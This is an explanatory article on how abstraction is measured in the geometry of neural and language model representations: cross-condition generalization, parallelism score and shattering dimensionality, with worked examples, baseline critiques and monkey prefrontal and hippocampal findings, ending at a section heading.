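# Abstract task geometry and cross-condition generalization in language model representations

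## Background: tasks, hidden states and linear readouts

The geometry of a representation is the arrangement of activity patterns inside a brain or an artificial neural network. It describes how similar the patterns for different situations are and in what directions they differ. Neuroscientists study this geometry to learn how a brain area encodes a task variable, which is any feature of a task that can take different values, such as the picture on a screen or the current rule. An encoding of a variable is abstract if a readout of that variable still works when the other features of the situation change. Researchers now also look for abstract encodings in large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues.

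### A task with a hidden rule

Looking for an abstract encoding of a rule requires a task that can be learned either by grasping the rule or by rote. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) introduces one with four nonsense words, such as baf, teq, zir and dru. On each trial, the learner gets one word and answers left or right. A correct answer earns $25 or $5, according to a fixed scheme, and a wrong one earns nothing. Suppose the correct answer is at first left for baf and teq, and right for zir and dru. After 15 to 32 trials, all four correct answers switch to the other side without announcement. They later switch back, and keep alternating in this way for 10 to 16 blocks of trials.

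A word doesn't indicate which of the two rules is in force, so the learner has to infer the rule from feedback. For this reason, the rule is called a latent context in the literature. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, gave monkeys an earlier task of this kind. They point out that the only thing trials under one rule have in common is that they tend to come before and after other trials under that rule.

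A learner that stores pairs of words and answers needs four errors to recover from a flip. It answers baf with left, earns nothing, and corrects that pair, then gets teq, zir and dru wrong too. One that has learned that there are two rules, each the mirror image of the other, needs only one error. After getting baf wrong, it answers teq, zir and dru correctly the first time each appears under the new rule. The two learners' answers differ only on the first appearances of these remaining words after a flip.

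A condition is one combination of values of all the task variables, so four words under two rules make eight conditions. Each condition determines the correct answer and its reward.

### The task as a prompt

A language model can learn a new task from its prompt while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. This ability is called in-context learning, where "context" means the preceding text, not the latent context of the task. A standard example is a prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends on "goodbye" for the model to translate. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, treat such lists of examples as a small part of in-context learning. They define it as any use of earlier parts of a sequence to improve later predictions, which includes following instructions, playing a role, continuing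 a series of numbers and working out what a pronoun refers to. The hidden-rule task fits this broader definition. Some of its examples conflict, so the right answer depends on which examples are recent.

To put the task into text, Zeng and Wang write each finished trial as one line containing the word, the response and the outcome. For the current trial they add only the word. They then compare how strongly the model favours "left" and "right" as the next text, and take the one it favours more as its answer. They complete the line with the correct response, whatever the model chose, and go on to the next word. A flip therefore shows up as a line that contradicts recent ones, such as a line pairing "baf" with "right" when the last few dozen lines paired it with "left". A session can run to 320 lines. Each session uses a new draw of nonsense words, so the model can gain little from word meanings.

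### Hidden states and firing rates as points

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes the standard design, the transformer, in which each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part that each compute an update and add it to the vector. The vector at one token position after one layer is called the hidden state. Many papers call it the residual stream because it is a running sum of the updates so far. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the model converts the final layer's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

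According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the feed-forward part of a layer works on each position separately, while attention draws on the states at the current position and all earlier ones. Any information a hidden state holds about previous trials must therefore have come through attention. This is how the vector at the word "zir" can carry information about the rule, even though no token in the prompt names the rule.

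A prompt produces a hidden state for each layer at each position, so the experimenter has to choose which ones to analyze. Zeng and Wang read two positions per trial. The first is just before the new word, when the model can have only an estimate of the rule carried over from earlier. The second is after the word and just before the answer, when both the word and the rule matter. They exclude the input vectors, which mostly reflect the token itself, and the last layer, which is too close to the choice of output.

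Recordings from a brain give data of the same form. *The shape of our thoughts*, a plain-language post by the researchers behind a study of neurons in the human brain, explains how. The firing rate of one cell, its number of spikes per unit of time, is a single number. The rates of many cells together form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per cell. Likewise, a hidden state with four thousand components is a point in a four-thousand-dimensional space. Averaging over all trials of a condition gives one point per condition, with the single trials scattered around it, and we can examine how the eight points are arranged in either system.

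The similarity is limited. Neurons are noisy, so the same picture evokes somewhat different firing each time, whereas a model run twice on the same prompt should produce the same hidden state. The clouds in a model come mainly from differences in the text before each trial. Experimenters can also read a model's entire hidden state, while electrodes record hundreds or perhaps thousands of cells out of many millions.

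### What a linear readout can show

To find out whether the points encode a variable, researchers train a linear classifier on them, leaving the network itself unchanged. The classifier multiplies each component of the vector by a weight, adds up the products, and labels the point "rule 1" if the total is above a threshold and "rule 2" if it is below. The boundary between the two labels is flat, so it is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. Alain and Bengio fitted such classifiers to the layers of artificial networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and called them probes, a name still in use.

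Linear decoding, which allows only flat boundaries, tests what information the next stage could use more or less directly, since a single unit further along could compute a weighted sum and apply a threshold. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, give the retina as an example of information that is harder to reach. It already contains everything needed for vision, but extracting it takes something as complicated as the visual system. The test is conservative because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, a failed linear probe does not prove the information absent, and a classifier with curved boundaries might still recover it.

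The classifier learns its weights on training trials, and its score comes from separate test trials. The separation matters because in a space with thousands of dimensions, some flat boundary can nearly always sort a few hundred training trials perfectly, even if only by fitting noise. Fusi and colleagues note that such a boundary fails on new trials, where the noise is different. Decoding accuracy is the share of test trials that the classifier labels correctly. With two equally common labels, guessing gives 50%.

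High decoding accuracy shows that the information is present and linearly readable, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists use by the network among the conclusions that researchers have drawn from a good score.

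A good score also doesn't show that the information is in a reusable form. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate this with a brain area, or a layer, in which each of the eight conditions has a pattern picked at random. Given enough dimensions, some flat boundary separates the four rule-1 points from the four rule-2 points. New trials of the same conditions fall close to the same points, so the score on held-out trials is high as well. But a classifier trained only on baf and teq does no better than guessing on zir and dru, because its boundary bears no relation to where those points lie. The rule can be decoded even though the code is only a list of eight separate cases, which is about what one would expect inside a learner that stores pairs.

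Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, use the example of berries that are red or blue and have one of two shapes. If the activity patterns for the four kinds of berry form a rectangle, with colour along one side and shape along the other, a classifier that learns to separate red from blue on berries of one shape also works on the other shape. If each pattern comes from cells that respond to only one combination of colour and shape, a classifier can still learn to separate red from blue when trained on all four kinds, but what it learns from one shape does not transfer to the other. The two arrangements contain the same information, but cross-condition generalization performance, the main measure of abstraction in this literature, distinguishes them by scoring a classifier on conditions left out of its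 training.

### Mixed selectivity

There is a good argument that complex behaviour depends on cells that respond to conjunctions, even though they look like a nuisance on this account. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, named the property mixed selectivity. A neuron has it if its activity reflects a mixture of several aspects of the task. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, illustrate it with coloured shapes. In a pure code, one cell fires for squares of any colour and another for anything red, whereas a mixed code has a cell that fires only for red squares. The mixing has to be nonlinear to matter, because a cell that adds a bit of activity for red and a bit for square contributes nothing beyond what the pure cells already provide.

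The hidden-rule task shows why nonlinear mixing is useful. Two of the words, baf and zir, under the two rules give four conditions. If every cell responds to the word, the rule, or a sum of both, the four conditions lie on a plane as the corners of a parallelogram. A flat boundary can separate the words or the rules, but it cannot separate the correct answers. The answer is "left" for baf under rule 1 and zir under rule 2, which sit at opposite corners, and "right" for the other two. This pattern is called exclusive or (XOR). Fusi and colleagues work through the same problem with sounds and visual contrast, and solve it with a single cell that responds to a nonlinear combination of the two. This cell moves the points out of their common plane to form a tetrahedron, which a flat boundary can split in any way. A learner that represents word and rule separately therefore cannot answer correctly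 until some step before the output combines them nonlinearly.

The gain increases with the size of the task. Two variables with ten values each make 100 conditions. By Fusi and colleagues' count, purely selective cells can represent these conditions in at most 19 dimensions, while nonlinear mixing allows up to 100. The number of distinctions a linear readout can make grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

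Rigotti and colleagues measured dimensionality in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a memory task with two visual cues. They estimated it by counting how many of the possible ways of splitting the task conditions a linear classifier could carry out on held-out trials. Dimensionality reached the maximum that the task allowed, but collapsed on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. The identity of both cues could still be decoded with high accuracy on those trials, so the collapse is hard to explain by the monkeys having missed or forgotten a cue. The nonlinearly mixed part of the activity had changed. This is a correlation, and nobody had removed the mixing to see whether errors followed.

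Researchers disagree about how common strong mixing is. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, find reports of it across sensory, prefrontal and motor cortex, and they suspect that some cells appear pure only because nobody has tested them on enough variables. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) reports only a limited amount of strong mixing in both areas.

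Mixing keeps many distinctions readable, but a representation should also let one readout stay valid in situations it was not trained on, and extra dimensions tend to make that harder. Fusi and colleagues give a mild example with two neurons, each encoding the loudness of sound at one ear, and a classifier that must decide which ear gets the louder sound. A classifier trained on six sounds in the full two-dimensional space can easily settle on a skewed boundary that fails on later sounds. If the two firing rates are reduced to their difference, the same six sounds are enough. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, describe this conflict as a trade-off between discriminability and generalizability. They suggest that many dimensions are better while the animal does not yet know which distinctions matter, and few are better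 once it does.

The trade-off is only partial, though. Bernardi and colleagues start with four points at the corners of a square, where each of two variables has its own direction, and push the corners out of the plane. If they push far enough, a flat boundary can make every split, including the diagonal one. A boundary learned from the two points on one edge still separates the two on the opposite edge if the distortion is not too large. In their simulations, a wide range of distortions allowed both.

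## The three measures and how they are computed

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off. Shattering dimensionality (SD) measures how many distinctions a linear readout can make, and cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) measures how well a readout transfers to new conditions. The parallelism score (PS), which needs no classifier, measures whether a variable shifts the activity in the same direction whatever the values of the other variables. Zeng and Wang apply CCGP, PS and ordinary decoding accuracy to the hidden states of language models.

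### Conditions and dichotomies

All three measures start from trials sorted by condition. In the hidden-rule task, baf-1 means the trials with baf under rule 1, baf-2 means those with baf under rule 2, and so on. A balanced dichotomy splits the eight conditions into two groups of four. There are 70 ways to choose four conditions out of eight, which counts each split twice, once for each half, so there are 35 balanced dichotomies. With four conditions, there are only three ways to split them into two pairs.

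A few of the 35 splits correspond to a task variable. Splitting by rule puts baf-1, teq-1, zir-1 and dru-1 on one side, and splitting by correct answer groups baf-1, teq-1, zir-2 and dru-2. Most of the others have no particular meaning, but Bernardi and colleagues score all 35 so they don't have to decide in advance which variables a brain area encodes.

The 35 scores depend on one another because the dichotomies overlap. Of the 34 dichotomies other than the rule, 16 agree with it on six of the eight conditions, and 18 agree with it on four. A classifier that reads the rule perfectly would therefore score 75% on any of the 16. For this reason, Bernardi and colleagues warn against using the spread of the 35 scores to estimate what chance would produce.

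### Decoding accuracy and shattering dimensionality

To find the decoding accuracy of one dichotomy, Zeng and Wang keep only trials with correct answers and draw 15 from each condition, which gives 120 vectors. An optional step compresses the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), keeping enough of the directions along which the trials vary most to account for 95% of the variance. They then split the trials into five parts, train a linear support vector machine (SVM) on four, and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been the test set once. The SVM places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points on either side. They repeat the whole procedure with fresh draws of trials and average the scores.

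Neural recordings need an extra step because electrodes pick up only a few neurons at a time. To build an artificial trial for a condition, Bernardi and colleagues randomly choose a real trial of that condition for each neuron and use the neuron's spike count from it. They set aside five trials per condition for testing and train on the rest.

SD is the average decoding accuracy over all balanced dichotomies:

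SD = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A₃₅) / 35

where A₁ to A₃₅ are the accuracies of the 35 dichotomies. An SD near 0.5 means that a linear readout can make hardly any of the distinctions, and an SD near 1 means that it can make all of them.

### Why most dichotomies are separable in high dimensions

SD tends to be high in any space with enough dimensions, whether or not the network has learned anything about the task. To separate a dichotomy, the classifier needs one weight per dimension such that the weighted sum is, say, +1 for four of the condition means and −1 for the other four. This gives eight equations in four thousand weights, and if the eight means are linearly independent, a solution exists for every assignment of signs.

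Cover's theorem, published in 1965, gives the exact count for any number of dimensions. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one point at a time. Let C(p, N) be the number of ways to give p points in N dimensions one of two labels so that a flat boundary through the origin separates the labels. When a new point arrives, each of these labellings extends to at least one labelling of the larger set. It extends to two if a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so C(p, N−1) of the labellings extend in two ways. This gives

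C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1)

and, after repeated substitution,

C(p, N) = 2 × [binom(p−1, 0) + binom(p−1, 1) + … + binom(p−1, N−1)]

where binom(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n.

The classifiers in this literature have a free threshold, so their boundaries need not pass through the origin, which has the same effect as adding one dimension. Eight points have 256 possible labellings. A flat boundary with a free threshold can produce 58 of them in two dimensions, 128 in three, 198 in four, 240 in five and all 256 in seven. The lecture notes *Artificial Neural Networks* (Mehlig, 2019) give the general pattern for boundaries through the origin. A random labelling has an even chance of being separable when there are two points per dimension, and in large spaces the chance drops steeply from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the number of points per dimension rises past two. Eight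 conditions in a space of thousands of dimensions are far below that ratio.

The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, which rules out alignments such as three points on a line or four in a plane. A factorized representation breaks this assumption. Suppose the eight conditions sit at the corners of a cube, with one edge direction for each of three variables. A flat boundary can then produce only 7 of the 35 balanced dichotomies. Three of these split the corners by the value of one variable, and the other four each separate a corner and its three neighbours from the rest. Placing the cube in a space with thousands of dimensions does not raise this number, because the corners still span only three dimensions. The other 28 dichotomies become readable only if the corners move out of this arrangement by a distance that is large compared with the noise.

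Bernardi and colleagues test for such a distortion by building artificial data with the eight conditions at the corners of a box. They adjust the lengths of the box's sides until CCGP for the task variables matches its value in the recordings, and then compare the SD of the box with the SD of the neurons. If the neurons' SD is clearly higher, their representation is not perfectly factorized.

### Cross-condition generalization performance

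Ordinary decoding tests a classifier on held-out trials from the same conditions it was trained on, whereas CCGP tests it on conditions left out of training. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) reports a case where the two scores differed. In one of the two monkeys studied, a classifier could decode the current rule from prefrontal neurons while a picture cue was on the screen, but CCGP for the rule was at chance.

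With eight conditions, the experimenter has to decide how many to leave out. Zeng and Wang leave out one on each side of the dichotomy, as do Bernardi and colleagues in their main analysis. For the rule, one possible split leaves out baf-1 and baf-2, trains on the other six conditions and tests on these two. Another leaves out baf-1 and teq-2. Any of the four rule-1 conditions can go with any of the four rule-2 conditions, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 splits. CCGP is the average accuracy over all of them:

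CCGP = (sum of the 16 test accuracies) / 16

Bernardi and colleagues also consider training on only one or two conditions per side, and note that larger training sets usually generalize better. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) uses a stricter version that fixes the values of all the other variables, trains on the two conditions that remain, and tests on every other setting of those variables. With three binary variables, this classifier trains on two conditions and is tested on the other six, while in the version with 16 splits it trains on six and is tested on two. A CCGP of 0.7 can therefore mean different things in different papers.

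### The parallelism score

PS uses only the condition means. A coding direction for the rule is the vector from the mean of a rule-2 condition to the mean of a rule-1 condition, for example from baf-2 to baf-1. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths.

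Each rule-1 condition needs a partner under rule 2. Bernardi and colleagues try every possible matching rather than assume that each word should be paired with itself, because the coding directions might line up better under another matching, such as one that pairs conditions with the same reward. The condition baf-1 can have any of four partners, teq-1 any of the remaining three, zir-1 either of the last two, and dru-1 the one left, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 matchings. One matching pairs every word with itself, six pair exactly two words with themselves, eight pair exactly one, and nine pair none.

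A matching yields four coding directions, which form six pairs. PS is the average cosine over the six pairs, for whichever of the 24 matchings makes that average highest:

PS = max over matchings of (cos θ₁₂ + cos θ₁₃ + cos θ₁₄ + cos θ₂₃ + cos θ₂₄ + cos θ₃₄) / 6

Here θ₁₂ is the angle between the first and second coding directions, and so on. Choosing the best of 24 matchings raises the score even when the means are random, so any baseline for PS has to include the same choice. The version in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* doesn't require this choice, because it compares only conditions that are identical except for the variable of interest.

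### A worked example

A case with two variables is small enough to compute by hand. Let shape s be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let colour c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. Three neurons, or three components of a hidden state, have the mean activity

(s, c, k·s·c)

and each also has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first component carries shape and the second carries colour. The third depends only on the combination. It is k for red squares and blue circles, and −k for red circles and blue squares. The number k thus sets the strength of the interaction component, the part of the representation that depends on both variables jointly. At k = 0 the four means are the corners of a flat square, and at k = 1 they form a regular tetrahedron.

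Going from the red circle to the red square changes the mean by (2, 0, 2k). Going from the blue circle to the blue square changes it by (2, 0, −2k). The cosine between these coding directions is (4 − 4k²)/(4 + 4k²), so

PS for shape = (1 − k²)/(1 + k²)

The only other way to do the matching is to pair each square with the circle of the other colour. This gives a cosine of 0, which doesn't change the maximum as long as k is at most 1.

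For CCGP, a classifier trains on red shapes and labels blue ones. Suppose it uses the red coding direction as its weights and puts its threshold halfway between the two red means. Blue squares then land at an average distance of (1 − k²)/√(1 + k²) on the correct side of the boundary, and so do blue circles. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, so

CCGP for shape = Φ(2(1 − k²)/√(1 + k²))

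where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At k = 0.5 this is Φ(1.34), or 0.91.

SD is computed from the accuracies on all three balanced dichotomies, this time with all four conditions in the training set. The first component is enough to read shape with an accuracy of Φ(2) = 0.98, and the second is enough to read colour with the same accuracy. The third dichotomy is the exclusive-or pattern, which separates red squares and blue circles from the other two conditions. Only the third component distinguishes these groups, so the accuracy is Φ(2k).

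| k | PS for shape | CCGP for shape | Decoding of the combination | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The middle row shows that abstraction and high SD can coexist. Compared with the flat square, a moderate interaction component lowers CCGP by seven points and raises the score on the combination by 34. If the noise's standard deviation falls to 0.25 and k stays at 0.5, CCGP and SD both exceed 0.99, while PS is still 0.6 because it doesn't depend on the noise.

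The numbers in the table depend on the type of classifier and on which splits CCGP averages over. The 0.50 at k = 0 holds for a classifier based on the difference between the two group means, which is zero in that case. Another fitting method could score above 0.50, because a boundary that cuts off one corner of the square gets three of the four means right. The CCGP column includes only transfer from one colour to the other. Averaging over every way of leaving out one condition per side would lower CCGP at k = 0 from 0.98 to 0.74, because it would add splits such as training on only red squares and blue circles. Shape and colour change together in that training set, so the classifier cannot separate their effects and scores 0.50 on the other two conditions. With eight conditions and three per side in the training set, this problem mostly goes away because the variables are less completely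 confounded.

Bernardi and colleagues checked their measures on an artificial network for which they knew what to expect. They trained it to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4, with the eight digits serving as the eight conditions. In the network's last hidden layer, only these two dichotomies had a CCGP and a PS significantly above the random baselines. SD was 0.96, and a linear classifier could decode all 35 dichotomies, so decoding accuracy alone would not have shown which two the network had learned to report.

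### Predicting transfer errors from the parallelism score

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, a theory of how such geometry develops during training, treat the same case of two binary variables in more general terms. Whatever the four condition means are, they split into a constant part, a part that changes sign with shape, a part that changes sign with colour, and an interaction part that changes sign with the product of the two. If these parts are perpendicular to one another, then

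PS for shape = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

where ν is the squared length of the interaction part divided by the squared length of the shape part. In the worked example, ν = k². PS for shape thus measures how weak the interaction is relative to the shape signal.

Their Proposition 1 gives the error rate of a shape classifier that trains on red items and is then tested on blue ones:

error ≈ Φ(−PS × d / (2σ))

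Here d is the distance between the mean blue square and the mean blue circle, and σ is the standard deviation of the blue trials along the classifier's direction. For k = 0.5, d is 2.24, σ is 0.5 and PS is 0.6. This gives an error of Φ(−1.34) = 0.09, which agrees with the CCGP of 0.91 in the table.

The formula makes three assumptions. First, it assumes that the classifier's direction is the difference between the red means, but an SVM can produce a different direction if the noise is stronger along some axes than others. Second, it assumes that the projections of the blue trials onto the classifier's direction are roughly Gaussian. Third, it assumes that the threshold is halfway between the two blue means, but the classifier is trained only on red items, so its threshold may be elsewhere.

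Even when the assumptions hold, PS alone does not determine the error rate, which also depends on d and σ. Bernardi and colleagues describe a trapezoid, whose two parallel sides have different lengths. If PS is 1 but the blue means are only 0.4 apart, instead of 2 as in the flat square, then with the same noise, accuracy on blue shapes drops from 0.98 to Φ(0.4), which is 0.66.

The assumption about the threshold also leaves out the effect of the angle between the shape and colour directions. Suppose there is no interaction and each variable moves the mean by the same amount, but the two directions meet at 75° instead of 90°. The four means then form a slanted parallelogram, and PS is still 1 for both variables. If a classifier keeps its red threshold, the blue squares lie closer to its boundary and the blue circles further away, or the other way round. With the noise of the worked example,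 its overall accuracy is 0.98 at 90°, 0.92 at 75° and 0.75 at 60°.

CCGP therefore drops as the coding directions of different variables become more aligned, but it can be high even when they are not orthogonal. Zeng and Wang describe the geometry in their models as orthogonal, but neither CCGP nor PS tests orthogonality. Showing it would require measuring the angles between these directions.

### Scores below chance

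A CCGP well below 0.5 means that the classifier is systematically wrong on the new conditions, which requires some structure in the representation.

Suppose a classifier on the flat square has to learn the combination of shape and colour, with red squares and blue circles as the positive class. If it trains on red squares against blue squares, it learns that red is positive. It then labels blue circles negative and red circles positive, both wrongly. CCGP for the combination is 0.02 at k = 0, even though ordinary decoding accuracy is 0.50. The two coding directions for the combination are exactly opposite.

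Reversed directions also occur in recordings. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded from epilepsy patients who used a joystick to chase moving prey across a screen. A classifier learned from hippocampal activity whether the patient's own avatar was on the left or the right. It scored 0.73 when applied to activity related to the position of the prey the patient was chasing, but 0.32 for a second prey that the patient was not chasing. A classifier trained on the chased prey scored 0.26 on the second prey. Scores from shuffled labels almost never strayed that far from 0.5. Chericoni and colleagues conclude that the axis is inverted for the second prey. Swapping the labels "left" and "right" would turn 0.32 into 0.68, so the left-right information carries over with its sign reversed.

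CCGP can also be low when a layer doesn't encode the variable, solely because of how CCGP leaves out conditions. Suppose a layer represents only the current word. The means of baf-1 and baf-2 then coincide, as do those of the other three pairs, and the four words lie about equally far apart. Ordinary decoding of the rule is at chance, but the CCGP score depends on which conditions are left out.

If the two left-out conditions involve the same word, such as baf-1 and baf-2, the training set contains the other three words under both rules. Their positions contain no information about the rule. The test trials from baf-1 and baf-2 lie in the same place, so accuracy is 0.5 wherever the boundary goes.

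If baf-1 and teq-2 are left out instead, the training set contains baf only under rule 2 and teq only under rule 1. Zir and dru appear under both rules, so they don't help the classifier tell the rules apart. The classifier learns that baf means rule 2 and teq means rule 1. It is then tested on baf under rule 1 and teq under rule 2, so with little noise it gets every trial wrong. The table gives the accuracy for all 16 splits.

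| Left out | baf-2 | teq-2 | zir-2 | dru-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baf-1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| teq-1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| zir-1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| dru-1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The average is (4 × 0.5 + 12 × 0)/16 = 0.125. PS does not reflect this, because it stays near 0. If each word is matched with itself, only noise separates the two means, so the four coding directions are unrelated. Every other matching gives a negative average. Word coding may well explain why Zeng and Wang report a CCGP of only 0.29 for the rule in the lower layers of their models before any extra training.

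The same effect can hide a real rule code. Suppose a representation adds a fixed shift for the rule to each word's position. A classifier that uses the difference between group means gets the left-out trials wrong if the words differ, unless the distance between the rules is more than about 0.58 times the distance between two words. An SVM does better when noise is low, because the words that occur under both rules in its training set reveal the direction of the shift. With more noise, differences between words can misalign its boundary too. A CCGP near 0.5 may therefore result from a real rule code and a strong word code that have opposite effects on the classifier.

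### Baselines

Researchers test whether a score is above chance by recomputing it on data from which they have removed the structure of interest. They do this in two main ways.

The simpler way is to shuffle the labels. Zeng and Wang keep the hidden states fixed, randomly reassign the labels of the two groups, and repeat the decoding analysis. Bernardi and colleagues reassign the condition of each trial, separately for every neuron. If the real accuracy lies outside the range of shuffled accuracies, the activity contains information about the dichotomy. This conclusion is weak in a high-dimensional space, where nearly every dichotomy can be decoded even when the eight means are random.

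Shuffled labels are also too lenient a baseline for CCGP. Shuffling mixes the trials of all conditions, which gives every condition nearly the same mean, so the scores cluster around 0.5. A random geometry, which places eight distinct means at random positions, produces a wider range of scores because with so few conditions some coding directions line up by chance. A code without any abstraction could therefore score above the shuffled range. Bernardi and colleagues compute both baselines and report the one with the larger spread, which is the random geometry for CCGP and the shuffle for PS and decoding accuracy.

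The second kind of baseline keeps the conditions distinct but destroys the relations between them. Zeng and Wang permute the features of each condition separately. For example, the value of component 17 might move to position 40 in all baf-1 trials but to position 8 in all teq-1 trials. Each condition's trials still form a compact cloud with the same internal shape, but the clouds no longer share any directions. Bernardi and colleagues also move the centre of each cloud to a random position, keeping the total variance between the centres the same. A CCGP or PS above this baseline shows that the conditions have more in common than eight separate cases would.

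The permutation removes all shared directions, so it doesn't show which variable the common structure belongs to. A meaningless dichotomy can exceed the baseline because it agrees with the rule on six of eight conditions. Comparing dichotomies helps, because if the network encodes the rule, the rule should score higher than the 16 dichotomies that agree with it this closely.

Neither baseline controls for the order of the trials. In the hidden-rule task, each rule stays in force for a whole block of trials, and neighbouring trials in a prompt share almost all of their preceding text, which alone may make their hidden states similar. A classifier could then learn to recognize each block's hidden states and still do well on a left-out word, since the trials with that word come from the same blocks. Shuffling the labels and permuting the features both destroy this similarity, so a score above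 either baseline could partly reflect it. Testing the classifier on blocks that supplied none of its training trials would show whether it does.

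## What recordings from prefrontal cortex and hippocampus showed

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues first applied CCGP, PS and SD together to recordings from two monkeys that had already learned a hidden-rule task. Later studies followed people as they learned such a task within a session or two, and monkeys as they learned a new task over several weeks.

### Monkeys that already knew the task

The monkey began each trial by holding down a button. One of four fractal images appeared for half a second, and the monkey then had to release the button or keep holding it. For two of the images, the correct action earned a drink. For the other two, it earned no drink but avoided a pause and a repeat of the trial. After 50 to 70 trials, without any signal, the correct action changed for all four images and the reward changed for two. The four images under two rules give eight conditions, which differ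 in three variables: rule, action and reward.

The monkeys inferred the rule. They were usually wrong on the first image after a switch, but they did better than chance on the first appearance of each of the other three images. After the first correct inference, they stayed at about 90% correct.

Bernardi and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. They analyzed two 900-millisecond periods. The first ended just before the new image could affect these areas, so for that period they sorted trials by the rule, action and reward of the previous trial. The second began 100 milliseconds after the image appeared. In the table, a variable counts as abstract if its CCGP was above the random-geometry baseline.

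| Area | Neurons | SD before image | Abstract before image | SD after image | Abstract after image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 629 | 0.70 | rule, reward | 0.88 | rule, reward, action |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal | 414 | 0.75 | rule, reward, action | 0.89 | reward, action |
| Anterior cingulate | 335 | 0.74 | rule, reward, action | 0.88 | reward, action (rule very weakly) |

Before the image appeared, a classifier could decode most of the 35 dichotomies in every area, but very few had a CCGP above chance. The variables in the table had the highest CCGP, and PS showed the same pattern. In the hippocampus, the previous action was decodable but not abstract. In each area, SD was higher than in any of the 100 CCGP-matched boxes, so none of the three representations was perfectly factorized.

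In the two prefrontal areas, the rule shifted activity in a similar direction whatever the previous action and reward had been. Trials under the same rule did not form a cluster there, so a measure of clustering would have found an abstract rule only in the hippocampus. The shift did not depend mainly on specialized cells, since neurons that responded to several variables also contributed to it.

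After the image appeared, the rule was no longer abstract in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, although its ordinary decoding accuracy was still about 0.9. Before the image, decoding accuracy in the anterior cingulate cortex was similar, but CCGP was about 0.8. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the change comes from nonlinear mixing, because the monkey has to combine the image with the rule to choose an action. The rise in SD fits this explanation, but they could not test it directly because the chosen action became decodable almost as soon as the image did, leaving too short an interval to analyze. The longer window also includes activity from after the decision.

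These analyses used only correct trials that came at least five trials after a switch and followed another correct trial. They therefore show how the three areas encode a rule the monkey has already worked out, but not what happens in the one or two trials when it discovers that the rule has changed.

### Errors and simulated networks

Bernardi and colleagues trained classifiers on correct trials and tested them on both correct and error trials. CCGP for the rule, measured before the image appeared, was significantly lower on error trials, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Ordinary decoding accuracy did not drop significantly in any area, which suggests that errors are associated with a change in the format of the rule code rather than a loss of information about the rule.

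The evidence for that contrast is weaker than it sounds. Decoding accuracy fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053, so in the two prefrontal areas the drops were nearly as large as those in CCGP. The drops in decoding accuracy were not significant because the estimates were about three times as uncertain. The data show that the rule transfers less well before errors, but not whether it also becomes harder to decode.

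Bernardi and colleagues also trained an artificial network on a simulated version of the task, where it learned by trial and error to predict how much reward each action would bring. Neither its input nor its output included the rule, yet in a considerable fraction of training runs the last layer represented the rule abstractly before the stimulus appeared. In other runs it did not, so learning this task does not guarantee the geometry. The representation of reward also became more abstract when the rule switched more often. This makes sense because the reward on the previous trial is the only outside evidence of a switch.

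### People who learned the task in one session

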